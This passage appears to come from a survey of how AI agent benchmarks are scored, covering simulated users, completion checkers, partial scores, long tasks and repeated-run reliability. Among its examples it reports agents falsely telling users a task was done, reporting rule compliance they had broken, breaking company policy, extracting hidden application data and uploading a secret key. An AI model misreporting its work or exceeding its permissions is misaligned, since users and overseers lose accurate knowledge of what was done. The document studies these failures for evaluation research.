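Changing the simulated user can change the score as much as changing the agent. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven models taking turns as the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the 114 retail tasks, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each pairing ran each task only once, but the 30-point gap on retail tasks is too large to be due to chance.

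They also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each simulated user had followed its instructions, and in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs the user had not. The most common error was to volunteer information, such as a name and phone number in the opening message. Runs with this error succeeded only about four percentage points less often on average, and in some settings they succeeded more often. But in successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user volunteered information, so the test was easier than the designers intended. Rarer errors had a larger effect, and the agent's success rate was 52 points lower when the user gave up too early, dropped its goal or accepted an outcome its instructions ruled out.

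ThinkingBox's simulated user runs on GPT-5.4-mini, which followed its instructions least reliably of the seven models. Its instructions in ThinkingBox are different, however, and Li and colleagues audited its replies themselves. Two language models checked 19,390 replies for contradictions and for consequential claims that neither the brief nor the conversation supported, and flagged 6.3%. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of 60 flagged replies and found nothing wrong with 60 that had passed, so the true rate is probably nearer 3%.

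The flagged share also depended on the agent, which is more worrying for comparisons. It was 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2, although nobody checked these separate figures by hand. An invented account number could lower an agent's score by sending it to the wrong record, while an unsupported confirmation could raise the score by getting the agent past an approval step. The audit didn't measure either effect, and it didn't count volunteered information as an error.

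*OSWorld 2.0* used a simpler check of its simulated user. The team prepared 20 intermediate points for each of 20 tasks and asked four candidate models to reply as the user. Annotators judged 95.8% of one model's replies reasonable and 100% of the other three models' replies, including those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose. This is good evidence that single replies make sense, but it doesn't show how the simulated user behaves over a longer exchange or whether a real person would have given the same information.

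Two studies compared simulated users with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer. These simulated customers tended to be polite and wordy, to give many details at once and to complain less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation led to lower success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

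They attribute the higher scores to the simulated users being so cooperative. That seems plausible, but they didn't test the possible causes separately, and Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that volunteered details alone explain little. A strong agent would usually have asked for those details anyway. The users' patience and clear answers may matter more.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. They chose 18 retail tasks according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.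 Some of this pattern probably comes from sorting tasks by only a few runs, as with LHAW's classes. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of five straight failures.

In one study, an agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, on the same pool of tasks. A benchmark with one simulated user can't reveal such a gap.

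For general-purpose models, then, scores are more likely to be too high than too low. In the larger study, they were too high by as much as 14 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons and real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

### What a question should cost

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user leaves the benchmark's designers with a scoring problem. Suppose the agent's best guess has a probability $g$ of being right, an answer would raise this to $q$, a correct result is worth $V$ and a question costs the user $c$. Asking is worthwhile when

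$$(q - g)\,V > c.$$

A benchmark that forbids questions, as Toolathlon does, in effect makes $c$ infinite. The best strategy is then always to guess, and an agent that guesses a discount correctly gets the same credit as one that found it in the records. If a benchmark provides a patient user and scores only the result, $c$ is zero, and an agent should ask whenever the answer might help at all. ThinkingBox's limit of ten replies caps how much an agent can ask but doesn't lower its score for asking.

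Ask-F1 penalizes unhelpful questions, but fairly lightly. If each useful question resolves a different blocker, an agent that asks $n$ questions, $h$ of them useful, on a task with $k$ blockers has an Ask-F1 of $2h/(n+k)$. Another question raises the expected score if its chance of being useful is above $h/(n+k)$, which is half the current Ask-F1. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 50% therefore raises its expected score by asking any question that has more than a 25% chance of being useful.

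Trinh and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. As before, asking breaks even when one question in four is useful, not counting a further reward for the share of blockers found. But a user who had to answer three pointless questions for every useful one might well switch the agent off. The training improved both the model's questions and its success rate on new tasks.

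No fixed penalty per question suits every user, since an interruption disrupts a busy manager more than a customer who is already in the chat. LHAW reports the success rate with and without questions, along with the number of questions asked, which is more informative. The number of questions still needs interpretation, because company policies in ThinkingBox sometimes require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes a record. A fixed penalty would lower the agent's score for following those policies.

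## Checking whether the work was done

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the guest won't learn this until check-in.

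Failed runs often look finished. For ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 84.9% of them, the agent's last message signalled that the job was done and asked no question. In 80.9%, the agent had also called a tool that changes data, and in 67.2%, its last tool result also contained no error. Even if all 41,827 successful runs in the same records ended with a message signalling completion and asking no question, about 62% of the runs that ended that way would be failures. The share would be lower for the strongest models alone, since they fail less often.

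The agent's final message is sometimes false. In one run, a bank employee asked for write access to an admin panel. The tool call failed because he already had read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first, but the agent told him it had updated his access. In other runs, the message is accurate but the work is wrong. An insurance customer asked for more time to pay, and company policy allowed her two extensions a year. The agent looked up her history and saw that she had already had two, but it granted a third and told her so, and no tool call returned an error.

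*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 648 cases in which an agent had failed all three attempts at a task. In 2.5% of them, the main fault was reporting an action that never happened. In another 14.2%, the agent declared the job complete without attempting some of the required steps. Agents invented actions less often than they acted and produced a wrong or incomplete result.

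### What a checker can inspect

A checker can use five kinds of evidence, and each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Whether the booking now contains the request | Damage in records the checker doesn't read |
| Changes between starting and final state | Everything the agent added, altered or deleted | Actions the agent later reversed, and data it only read |
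| Server logs | Which requests each application received, and with what inputs | Work on local files, and the quality of the result |
| Record of the agent's actions | Which calls the agent made, in what order, and what came back | Effects that no tool result mentioned |
| Final message | What the agent told the user | Whether it is true |

In the example of Mrs Novak's invoice, a check of the final state finds a sent invoice for €480 and passes the run. Comparing the final state with the starting state might also show that the agent overwrote another customer's address. *Agent-Diff* (2026) checks runs by this kind of comparison, in 224 tasks that use the programming interfaces of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar.

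Even that comparison can miss some actions. If the agent emailed the customer list to an outsider and then deleted the sent message, the mailbox could end up as it started, but the mail server's log would still contain the request.

The record of actions is easy to misuse. Many tests before WebArena misused it by requiring one fixed sequence of actions. Microsoft describes a test that expects the agent to look up the booking, look up the customer, change the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. An agent that read the ticket first, skipped an unnecessary lookup or repeated a failed one would fail despite doing the job. The record is more useful for checking rules about single actions, such as a ban on contacting a certain person.

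### Comparing the result with an expected answer

Toolathlon's scripts compare the final state with a correct answer. For the homework task, the submissions never change, so the task's author can work out the right grades in advance. Other tasks depend on information that changes, such as train times or Nvidia's current shareholders. For these, the script follows a reference procedure to look up the answer when it checks the run.

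If the checking script looks up the answer when it runs, a correct agent won't fail because a stored answer is out of date. But if a timetable changes after the agent reads it and before the script does, the agent will still fail for reporting what was true when it looked.

A script can also reject a reasonable answer that its author didn't anticipate. In the recruitment task, a script that accepted only the university where Alice Jackson earned her master's degree would fail an agent that entered her other university, which might be unfair. Li and colleagues describe their matching as robust, meaning that it tolerates some variation, but someone still has to decide in advance which variations to accept.

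An agent can make a mistake and still pass if the mistake affects only data the script doesn't read. If the homework script compared only the grades for the second assignment, an agent that also wiped the grades for the first would pass. A script therefore catches damage to unrelated records only if its author thought to check for it.

Li and colleagues prefer scripts to language-model judges, arguing that fixed rules are more reliable and reproducible. The case for reproducibility is strong, since a script gives the same final state the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong. Bandi and colleagues object that writing tasks and checkers by hand is so expensive that it has kept such benchmarks below 250 tasks. That fits Toolathlon, with 108 tasks, and MCPMark, with 127, but ThinkingBox has since reached 507, all with executable checks.

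### Requiring every check to hold

ThinkingBox compares a hash of the whole final database with a hash of the expected one. These hashes work like the checksums described earlier. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution. The comparison can also detect damage to an unrelated booking, even if no one predicted it.

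In symbols, the checker first extracts the side effects of the run and then combines its checks:

$$e = \Delta_x(s_0, s_T, \rho), \qquad V(x,\rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho).$$

Here $x$ is the task, $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the states at the start and the end, $\rho$ is the record of the run, and $\Delta_x$ is the procedure that finds the side effects $e$. Each check $c_i$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the second formula, the verdict on a run is the product of all $m$ checks, so a run that fails one check out of ten scores 0, the same as a run that fails all ten.

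Of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed, 77.6% had a wrong value in some field, 25.4% lacked an expected record or change, and 43.3% contained an extra one, such as a duplicate ticket. Because these groups overlap, it is unclear how many runs would have passed if the checker had ignored extra changes, but extra changes were common enough that ignoring them would be risky.

The method needs one correct end state. Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible outcomes, which avoids many unfair failures but also excludes a lot of ordinary office work. Differences in wording could also cause unfair failures. An agent that wrote "far from the lifts" instead of "away from elevators" would fail unless the comparison accepted different wording in free text.

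An agent can satisfy the customer and still fail a run by not following company policy. In one run, a retail customer asked for an update on a support ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and reported its status, and the customer replied that this solved the problem. The run failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, as the policy required. The staff handling the parcel might have noticed the missed step, though the customer would not have.

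The verdict depends much less on what the agent tells the user. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the checker ignores the final message, so an agent could make the right change to a booking, tell the guest the wrong dates and still pass. In the other 30, a language model also checks the message against a narrow yes-or-no question. For the quiet room, the question is whether the agent said that the preference depends on availability. Other questions include whether the agent kept a hotel's confidential classification secret.

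### Judging an answer claim by claim

Many MCP-Atlas tasks ask the agent to find something out, so the result is an answer and not a changed record. Bandi and colleagues give each task a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. A language model reads the agent's final answer and gives each claim 1 if the answer fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The average is called coverage, and a run passes if

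$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \ge 0.75,$$

where $n$ is the number of claims and $s_j$ is the score for claim $j$.

The strictness of this threshold depends on how many facts the user asks for. Suppose the user wants a supplier's name, the end date of its contract, the notice period and the annual fee. An agent that gets only the fee wrong has a coverage of 3/4 and passes. If the user had asked for only three of these facts and the agent got one wrong, its coverage would be 2/3 and it would fail. But a user who is about to pay the supplier needs the correct fee, even if the other three facts are right.

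In principle, the method accepts any route to the answer and doesn't penalise an agent for its style. But it can reject a correct answer if the live data have changed since experts wrote the claims, or if the judge doesn't recognise a different wording of the same fact. It can also accept an answer that contains all the listed facts along with several false ones, because the list doesn't cover the false ones. An agent could also pass without looking up the facts if its model had already learned them.

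Claim-by-claim judging checks only the final answer, so it misses any harm the agent does to the applications. An agent could delete a Notion page, give a correct answer and still pass. The method is therefore reasonable for research tasks but unsuitable by itself for tasks that change data.

Bandi and colleagues had three language models score every task to see how much the choice of judge affected the results. A model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge, but the rankings changed little. The top three models in their comparison, Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 82.2%, 79.1% and 78.2%, so changing the judge can shift a model's score by about as much as the gaps between them.

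### Adding up checkpoints

*OSWorld 2.0* splits each task's desired result into weighted checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The checker looks for all of them in the final state, and the agent can reach them in any order. For the expense claim, separate checkpoints can cover the amount, the account code and the supporting documents. A run gets a partial score for the checkpoints it passes and counts as complete only if it passes them all.

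Most checkpoints use code to inspect files and records. Language models judge the rest by answering yes-or-no checklists, for example on whether an edited image looks as requested or an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of the score on any one task. The team accepted a judge's instructions only after testing them on correct results and on wrong ones that were easy to mistake for correct.

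Checkpoints can fail good work over harmless differences in format. The team made the checks more tolerant when the range of correct outputs was limited, and otherwise made the request more precise or dropped the task. Checkpoints can also accept wrong work if they test too little. For example, if a task requires the shortest walking route but the checkpoint examines only the places along the way, a driving route through the same places gets credit.

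For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* also includes separate checks for harmful side effects. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab as requested, but included a file containing a secret access key. Another had about 398 MB of free disk space and filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio. The benchmark lists such problems in a separate safety report, so they don't show up in the completion rate.

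A check of the final state also gives an agent the same credit however it got there. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. A user who just wants a form filed may not mind if the agent bypasses the interface, but it matters more in a benchmark meant to measure how well agents operate a screen. Hidden data may also include things the user never meant the agent to see.

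### Combining several records of a run

Claw-Eval combines three kinds of evidence. The harness keeps a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't reach, each simulated service logs the requests it receives, and the checker takes a snapshot of the files and other results after the run. A later benchmark, *ClawTrack* (2026), grades runs on the same three kinds.

Ye and colleagues wrote 2,159 checks for 300 tasks, some in code and some for a language-model judge. They combine the results as

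$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}}).$$

Completion is the weighted share of the task done, and robustness is the share of tool types from which the agent got a successful response after an artificial fault. Safety is 1 unless the agent takes an action that the task's rules forbid, which reduces both safety and the whole score to 0.

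In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list has three people called Zhang. Sending the message to any of them without asking breaks a rule. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts. A checker that only looked for a well-written message to a Manager Zhang might have passed them.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the coded safety checks as a judge. They gave the judge the full record of actions and the checker's source code, but it missed 12 of the 27 violations that the code had found in runs by five models. When they added the complete server logs, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. Human reviewers who didn't know which system had flagged a case agreed with the code on all 12. So the code did better because it applied the rules mechanically,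 and extra evidence didn't make the judge apply them reliably.

The comparison can't reveal violations that the code missed, because it covered only the 27 cases the code had found. Only 86 of the 300 tasks have rules about forbidden actions. In the others, an agent could damage an unrelated record and no rule would set the score to zero, even though the log would show the request. ThinkingBox's comparison of whole databases is safer in this respect, but Claw-Eval's rules can catch a forbidden message that leaves the database unchanged. These rules can also be too severe, since a trivial breach and a disastrous one both bring the score to zero. Ye and colleagues chose this deliberately, and they record the type of each violation so that others can apply graded penalties.

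The main results come from runs without artificial faults, where robustness is automatically 1. Under the formula, every run without a safety violation then starts with 0.2 points. A run passes at 0.75, so the agent needs a completion score of only $(0.75 - 0.2)/0.8$, or about 69%.

### Binary and partial scores

Binary completion can make an agent that does most things right look poor. Suppose a task has 27 checks and an agent has an independent 94% chance of passing each one. Its average partial score is 94%, but it passes all 27 in only

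$$0.94^{27} \approx 19\%$$

of runs. With ten such checks it would complete the task 54% of the time, and with 50 checks only 5%. A benchmark's builders can thus lower the completion rate just by checking more things.

In the best result on *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If each task had 27 independent checks, completing 20.6% of tasks would require about a 94% chance of passing each check. With a 54.8% chance, it would complete about one task in 11 million. Its passes and failures must therefore cluster by task. The completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the partial score, which leaves 34.2 points for the other 79.4% of tasks, an average of about 43% on each.

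The clustering has two likely causes. Some tasks are easier for the agent than others, and checks within a task depend on one another. For example, an agent that picks the wrong receipt will probably get the amount, the date and the attachment wrong. The averages can't separate these two effects.

Clustering also explains how two agents can have nearly the same partial score but finish different amounts of work. Using the same kind of batched actions, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.9% and completed 18.2%. In an analysis of single runs, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, so Opus got its points from fewer tasks. The gap in completed tasks is only about six out of 108, so chance could account for part of it.

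Partial scores are most informative when few runs succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nine tasks and MiniMax M3 completed five, which is weak evidence that Sonnet is better. Their partial scores of 41.5% and 22.3% are much stronger evidence. Individual checkpoints are even more useful to developers because they show whether an agent tends to fail at the start of a task or on a detail at the end.

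The score overstates an agent's work when the agent misses the step that gives the rest its value. For example, an expense claim task might have 20 equally weighted checks, 19 on the claim's fields and attachments and one on whether the agent submitted it. An agent that prepared a perfect claim but never submitted it would score 95%, and the employee would get no money. Checking only for submission isn't enough either, because some *OSWorld 2.0* agents submitted the claim with wrong fields or incomplete documents. Giving submission more weight would help. Benchmark builders could also multiply the score by the result of the submission check, as Claw-Eval does with safety, but an agent that prepared a nearly perfect draft without submitting it would then score zero.

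How much credit unfinished work deserves depends on the state it leaves behind. If an agent drafts a claim but doesn't submit it, an employee can press "submit" and still save most of an afternoon. If an agent cancels a flight and then fails to book the replacement, it may pass half the checks but leave the traveller worse off than before.

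## Task length and repeated runs

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the agent never repairs an error, it will finish 37% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. Completion rates would fall with length even if no step became harder.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests. Each product has an average of 32 test plans, and a build counts as working only if it passes all of them. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a working product in at most 65% of builds. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each plan would pass all 32 about 52% of the time, so the number of plans is enough to explain the gap. By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in the pass rate for each plan can greatly increase the share of working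 builds. Over three releases of one model family, the success rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53%.

It is harder to find out whether the same piece of work becomes more difficult when it belongs to a long job.

### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), published in December, tests agents on 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later subtasks use decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones, and a run can take thousands of steps. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a whole project.

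The lack of finished projects is only weak evidence that project length lowers an agent's chance of completing each subtask. If every project had just five subtasks and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would finish fewer than one project in a hundred, so it would probably finish none of the 32 even without such an effect.

The better evidence comes from some subtasks that Chua ran both alone and inside complete projects, using the same scoring criteria. Agents did substantially worse on them inside the projects. They had to get the same amount right in both cases, so something about being part of a long job made the subtasks harder.

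An agent could do worse on a late subtask than on the same subtask alone for at least two reasons. It may be building on its own earlier mistakes, or it may have made no mistakes yet but work less well because its context is crowded with old material. An experimenter could separate the two by restoring correct files and records before the late subtask while leaving the agent's history in place. If the agent still did worse than it does on the subtask alone, the long history would be the cause.

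In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in professional work. They rebuilt 11 projects, such as financial due diligence and drafting legal contracts, from real materials and divided them into 150 subtasks. The agent carries its own files from one subtask to the next, and nobody replaces a faulty file with a correct one. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower (out of 100) on the final package than on the subtasks. In one package, the closing memo and the task register gave different accounts of what was holding the project up.

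This gap is harder to interpret than Chua's, because Liu and colleagues also judged whether the files in the final package agreed with one another and whether a client could accept the package as a whole. Some of the drop may come from that stricter test. But the disagreement between the memo and the register is a real fault, and a benchmark that scored each file separately could miss it.

### Completion rates on longer tasks

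Most benchmarks can only compare their longer tasks with their shorter ones. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 45 minutes. None of the models shown completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones.

The decline is steep, but the groups are small because the benchmark has only 108 tasks. If the longest group had 15 tasks and an agent had a 10% chance of completing each, it would complete none of them about 21% of the time. Longer tasks probably also have more checkpoints, which by itself lowers completion rates.

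Partial scores avoid that second problem. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 30%. Of the tasks that take a person over two hours, 76.3% were hard, compared with 57.4% of those between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of those under half an hour. So the parts of long tasks seem to be harder for agents, not just more numerous. *OSWorld 2.0* also says that partial scores stay high on the longest workflows. That seems inconsistent with these figures, although the five models include some weak ones, which lower the average.

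Short tasks were often difficult too. Only 11.1% of the tasks under half an hour (apparently one of nine, judging by the percentages) were easy for the agents, meaning an average partial score above 70%. Closing a moving pop-up, for example, is trivial for a person but hard for an agent that works from occasional screenshots. The team contrasts this with research on software tasks, where human completion time predicts agents' success much better.

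Toolathlon's results seem to point the other way. Li and colleagues sorted its tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns across all models. The group with the fewest turns was generally the easiest, but the group with the most was no harder than the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored higher on the group with the most turns than on the middle group.

The way tasks were grouped may explain much of this. A task that needs 40 turns will land in the middle group if most models give up after 15. Abandoned long tasks would then make the middle group look hard, while the top group would contain tasks that agents kept working on, sometimes successfully. Li and colleagues suspect that agents often end a task before they have looked at enough of the available information. With 36 tasks in each group, a difference of several points could also be due to chance. The finding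 is another reason to distrust turn counts as a measure of difficulty, but it is weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of task length that doesn't depend on the agent being tested. The intrinsic horizon, $H^*$, is the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8, even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps repeating a failed step.

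They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into an existing task. For the homework task, this could mean checking each student's enrolment before entering a grade. Breadth extension joins $k$ separate tasks into one, which gives

$$H^*_{\text{breadth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H^*_i + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ is the extra work of switching between the tasks and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. Adding a second course to grade would be an extension of this kind.

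Across more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, performance fell as tasks grew longer, but the length at which agents broke down varied a lot by type of work. Agents controlling a simulated robot could fail abruptly after a few consecutive actions, while web agents handled a similar number. Step counts are therefore not directly comparable between benchmarks. Depth extension, which lengthens a task by inserting a step, also cannot reliably isolate the effect of length, because the inserted step may itself be difficult.

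ThinkingBox shows that a task's content can affect success more than its length. Its retail tasks take 4.4 actions on average and its car insurance tasks 4.7, yet the 14 models without extra training averaged 58.8% on retail and 33.2% on insurance. Hotel bookings take 8.8 actions, but the models did better on them than on insurance, averaging 39.6%. The policy that agents must follow for insurance tasks is more than twice as long as the one for retail, which may partly explain the gap between the two. The models may also know more about online shopping.

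### What goes wrong in long runs

Agents in long runs often lose track of conditions they were given at the start. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they dropped explicit instructions about file formats and file names. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tested this with 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The rules and thresholds differ from task to task, so an agent can't rely on a handbook it has seen before. The best of 30 configurations passed 36.2% of its runs, and most of those using frontier models passed less than 25%. Agents lost details of the rules as the work went on. They also let plausible requests they came across during the work override the handbook, even though they may still have remembered the rule.

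Some agents miss information that arrives during a task. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent reviews purchase requests and enters the approved ones in a workbook. While it is reading one request, a team-chat message overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors again. These changes make the correct final list different from the one the agent would have drawn up at the start, so it has to revisit decisions it has already made.

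GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both failed this task. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus kept the workbook intact but missed one approval, Emily's for Salesforce. Overwriting a row could happen just as easily in a two-minute task, but missing an approval is more typical of a long task, where the agent has many messages to reconcile and has already begun to carry out a plan. The team thinks that once an early decision has become part of the plan, the agent often doesn't redo the work when later evidence calls for it.

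Agents also often stop early. Li and colleagues observed that the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes neglected part of a Toolathlon request or gave up before finishing. Raising the step limit doesn't help. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. With the 500-step limit it used only 95 on average, so most of its failures can't have come from running out of steps.

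Finally, many agents submit work without checking it, as with the faulty expense claims in *OSWorld 2.0*. Every model examined spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing them. These models failed most of their tasks, so the low figure probably doesn't mean that there was little to repair. More checking would not always be enough. Chen found that some agents ran a required check and then acted against its result, and some reported following rules they had broken.

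Wang and colleagues used a language model to assign causes to failed runs and found that planning and memory errors became dominant in longer tasks. On 40 runs, agreement between two human annotators was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's agreement with the human labels was 0.84. The exact share of failures assigned to each cause can't mean much if people often disagree about why a run failed. A single run can also have several causes, for instance when an agent forgets a condition and therefore makes a bad plan.

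### Counting successes over repeated runs

One failed run doesn't show whether an agent is unable to do a task or slipped once. Running the task again from the same starting state helps to separate the two. Suppose an agent runs a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. The usual estimates for $k$ attempts are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

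Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs picked at random succeeded, and pass^k is the probability that all of them did. A benchmark reports the average of each over all its tasks. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure how dependable an agent is.

For example, say an agent grades the homework five times and gets all the grades right in three of those runs. Its pass@1 is 60%. The five runs form ten possible pairs. Both runs failed in one pair, so pass@2 is 90%. Both succeeded in three pairs, so pass^2 is 30%.

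Pass@k is informative when someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, as a programmer can with code that has tests. It also requires every attempt to start from the same state. A benchmark uses a script to reset the state, but a shop owner whose agent has refunded the wrong customer can't restore the shop's earlier state and let the agent try again. Pass^k is more relevant for work that nobody checks.

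On Toolathlon, with three runs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@1 of 38.6%, a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. These figures imply that it passed 22 tasks in all three runs, 25 in two, 9 in one and 52 in none. If it had had the same 38.6% chance on every task, pass@3 would have been about 77% and pass^3 about 6%. The actual results are much closer together because it reliably passed some tasks and reliably failed many others.

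### Twenty runs per task in ThinkingBox

Three runs give only a rough estimate of reliability. Li and colleagues ran each ThinkingBox task 20 times, so they could measure it much more closely.

| | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks passed every time | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
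| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 passed nearly half of the tasks in all 20 runs, and only 160 tasks had mixed results, passing in some runs and failing in others. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, the probability of passing a given task all 20 times would be $0.665^{20}$, or about 0.03%. Its reliability must therefore vary greatly between tasks, and the average of 66.5% describes few of them well.

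Qwen3.8-27B is less than 15 points behind Opus on pass@1, but its results are less consistent. It solved more tasks at least once than Opus did, but solved only 38 every time. On 415 tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A company that tried it once on each kind of request might be pleased with the result, then find that the same request failed the following week.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are an even clearer example, since their pass@1 scores are within a point of each other, but Astra passed 231 tasks in every run and Kimi passed only 68. Astra would be the better choice for unattended work if users could tell in advance which tasks it can do. Kimi is more useful where a person or program can check each result and reset the applications, because it found a correct solution at least once on all but 31 tasks.

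Some of the published pass^20 figures are estimates rather than strict counts. Li and colleagues say they average $(c/20)^{20}$ over the tasks, where $c$ is the number of successful runs out of 20, because the standard formula scores a task with even one failure as zero and so distinguishes poorly between weak models. With their formula, a task passed 19 times out of 20 still contributes 36%. Qwen passed 7.5% of tasks in all 20 runs, but its published figure is 10.93%. Opus's published 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507 tasks, which is consistent with a strict count. Counted strictly, the gap between the two models is 40 percentage points instead of 37.

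Several things other than the agent's own reliability affect these numbers:

- The simulated user doesn't word its replies the same way every time, so the 20 runs are 20 slightly different conversations. Real customers vary too, and this makes the test more realistic.
- Technical faults, such as a model provider's error, count as failures. This hardly matters for pass@1, but if 1% of runs failed for such reasons, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks.
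- Twenty successes don't prove that an agent will always succeed. They are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of 86%.

Consistent failure is harder to interpret than consistent success. The 106 tasks that Opus never passed may require a skill it lacks, or Opus may misread a company policy the same way every time. Some of the tasks could also be faulty.

Mixed results show that the agent can produce a correct run, and training can build on that. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on other tasks, rewarding it whenever the checker passed a run. They left out tasks that the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed, since it could learn little from 20 identical results. The model's pass@1 on ThinkingBox rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

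### Sampling error

Toolathlon and *OSWorld 2.0* each have 108 tasks, and another 108 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. If an agent runs each of $M$ tasks once and succeeds on a share $p$, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.386 \times 0.614}{108}} \approx 0.047.$$

A score of 38.6% thus has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 48% and includes the scores of several competing models.

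Li and colleagues ran Toolathlon three times per model and report a standard deviation of 2.7 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs. This understates the uncertainty of the score because all three runs used the same 108 tasks. If these happened to be easier for Sonnet than similar tasks would be, every run would score too high by the same amount, and the standard deviation would not include that error.

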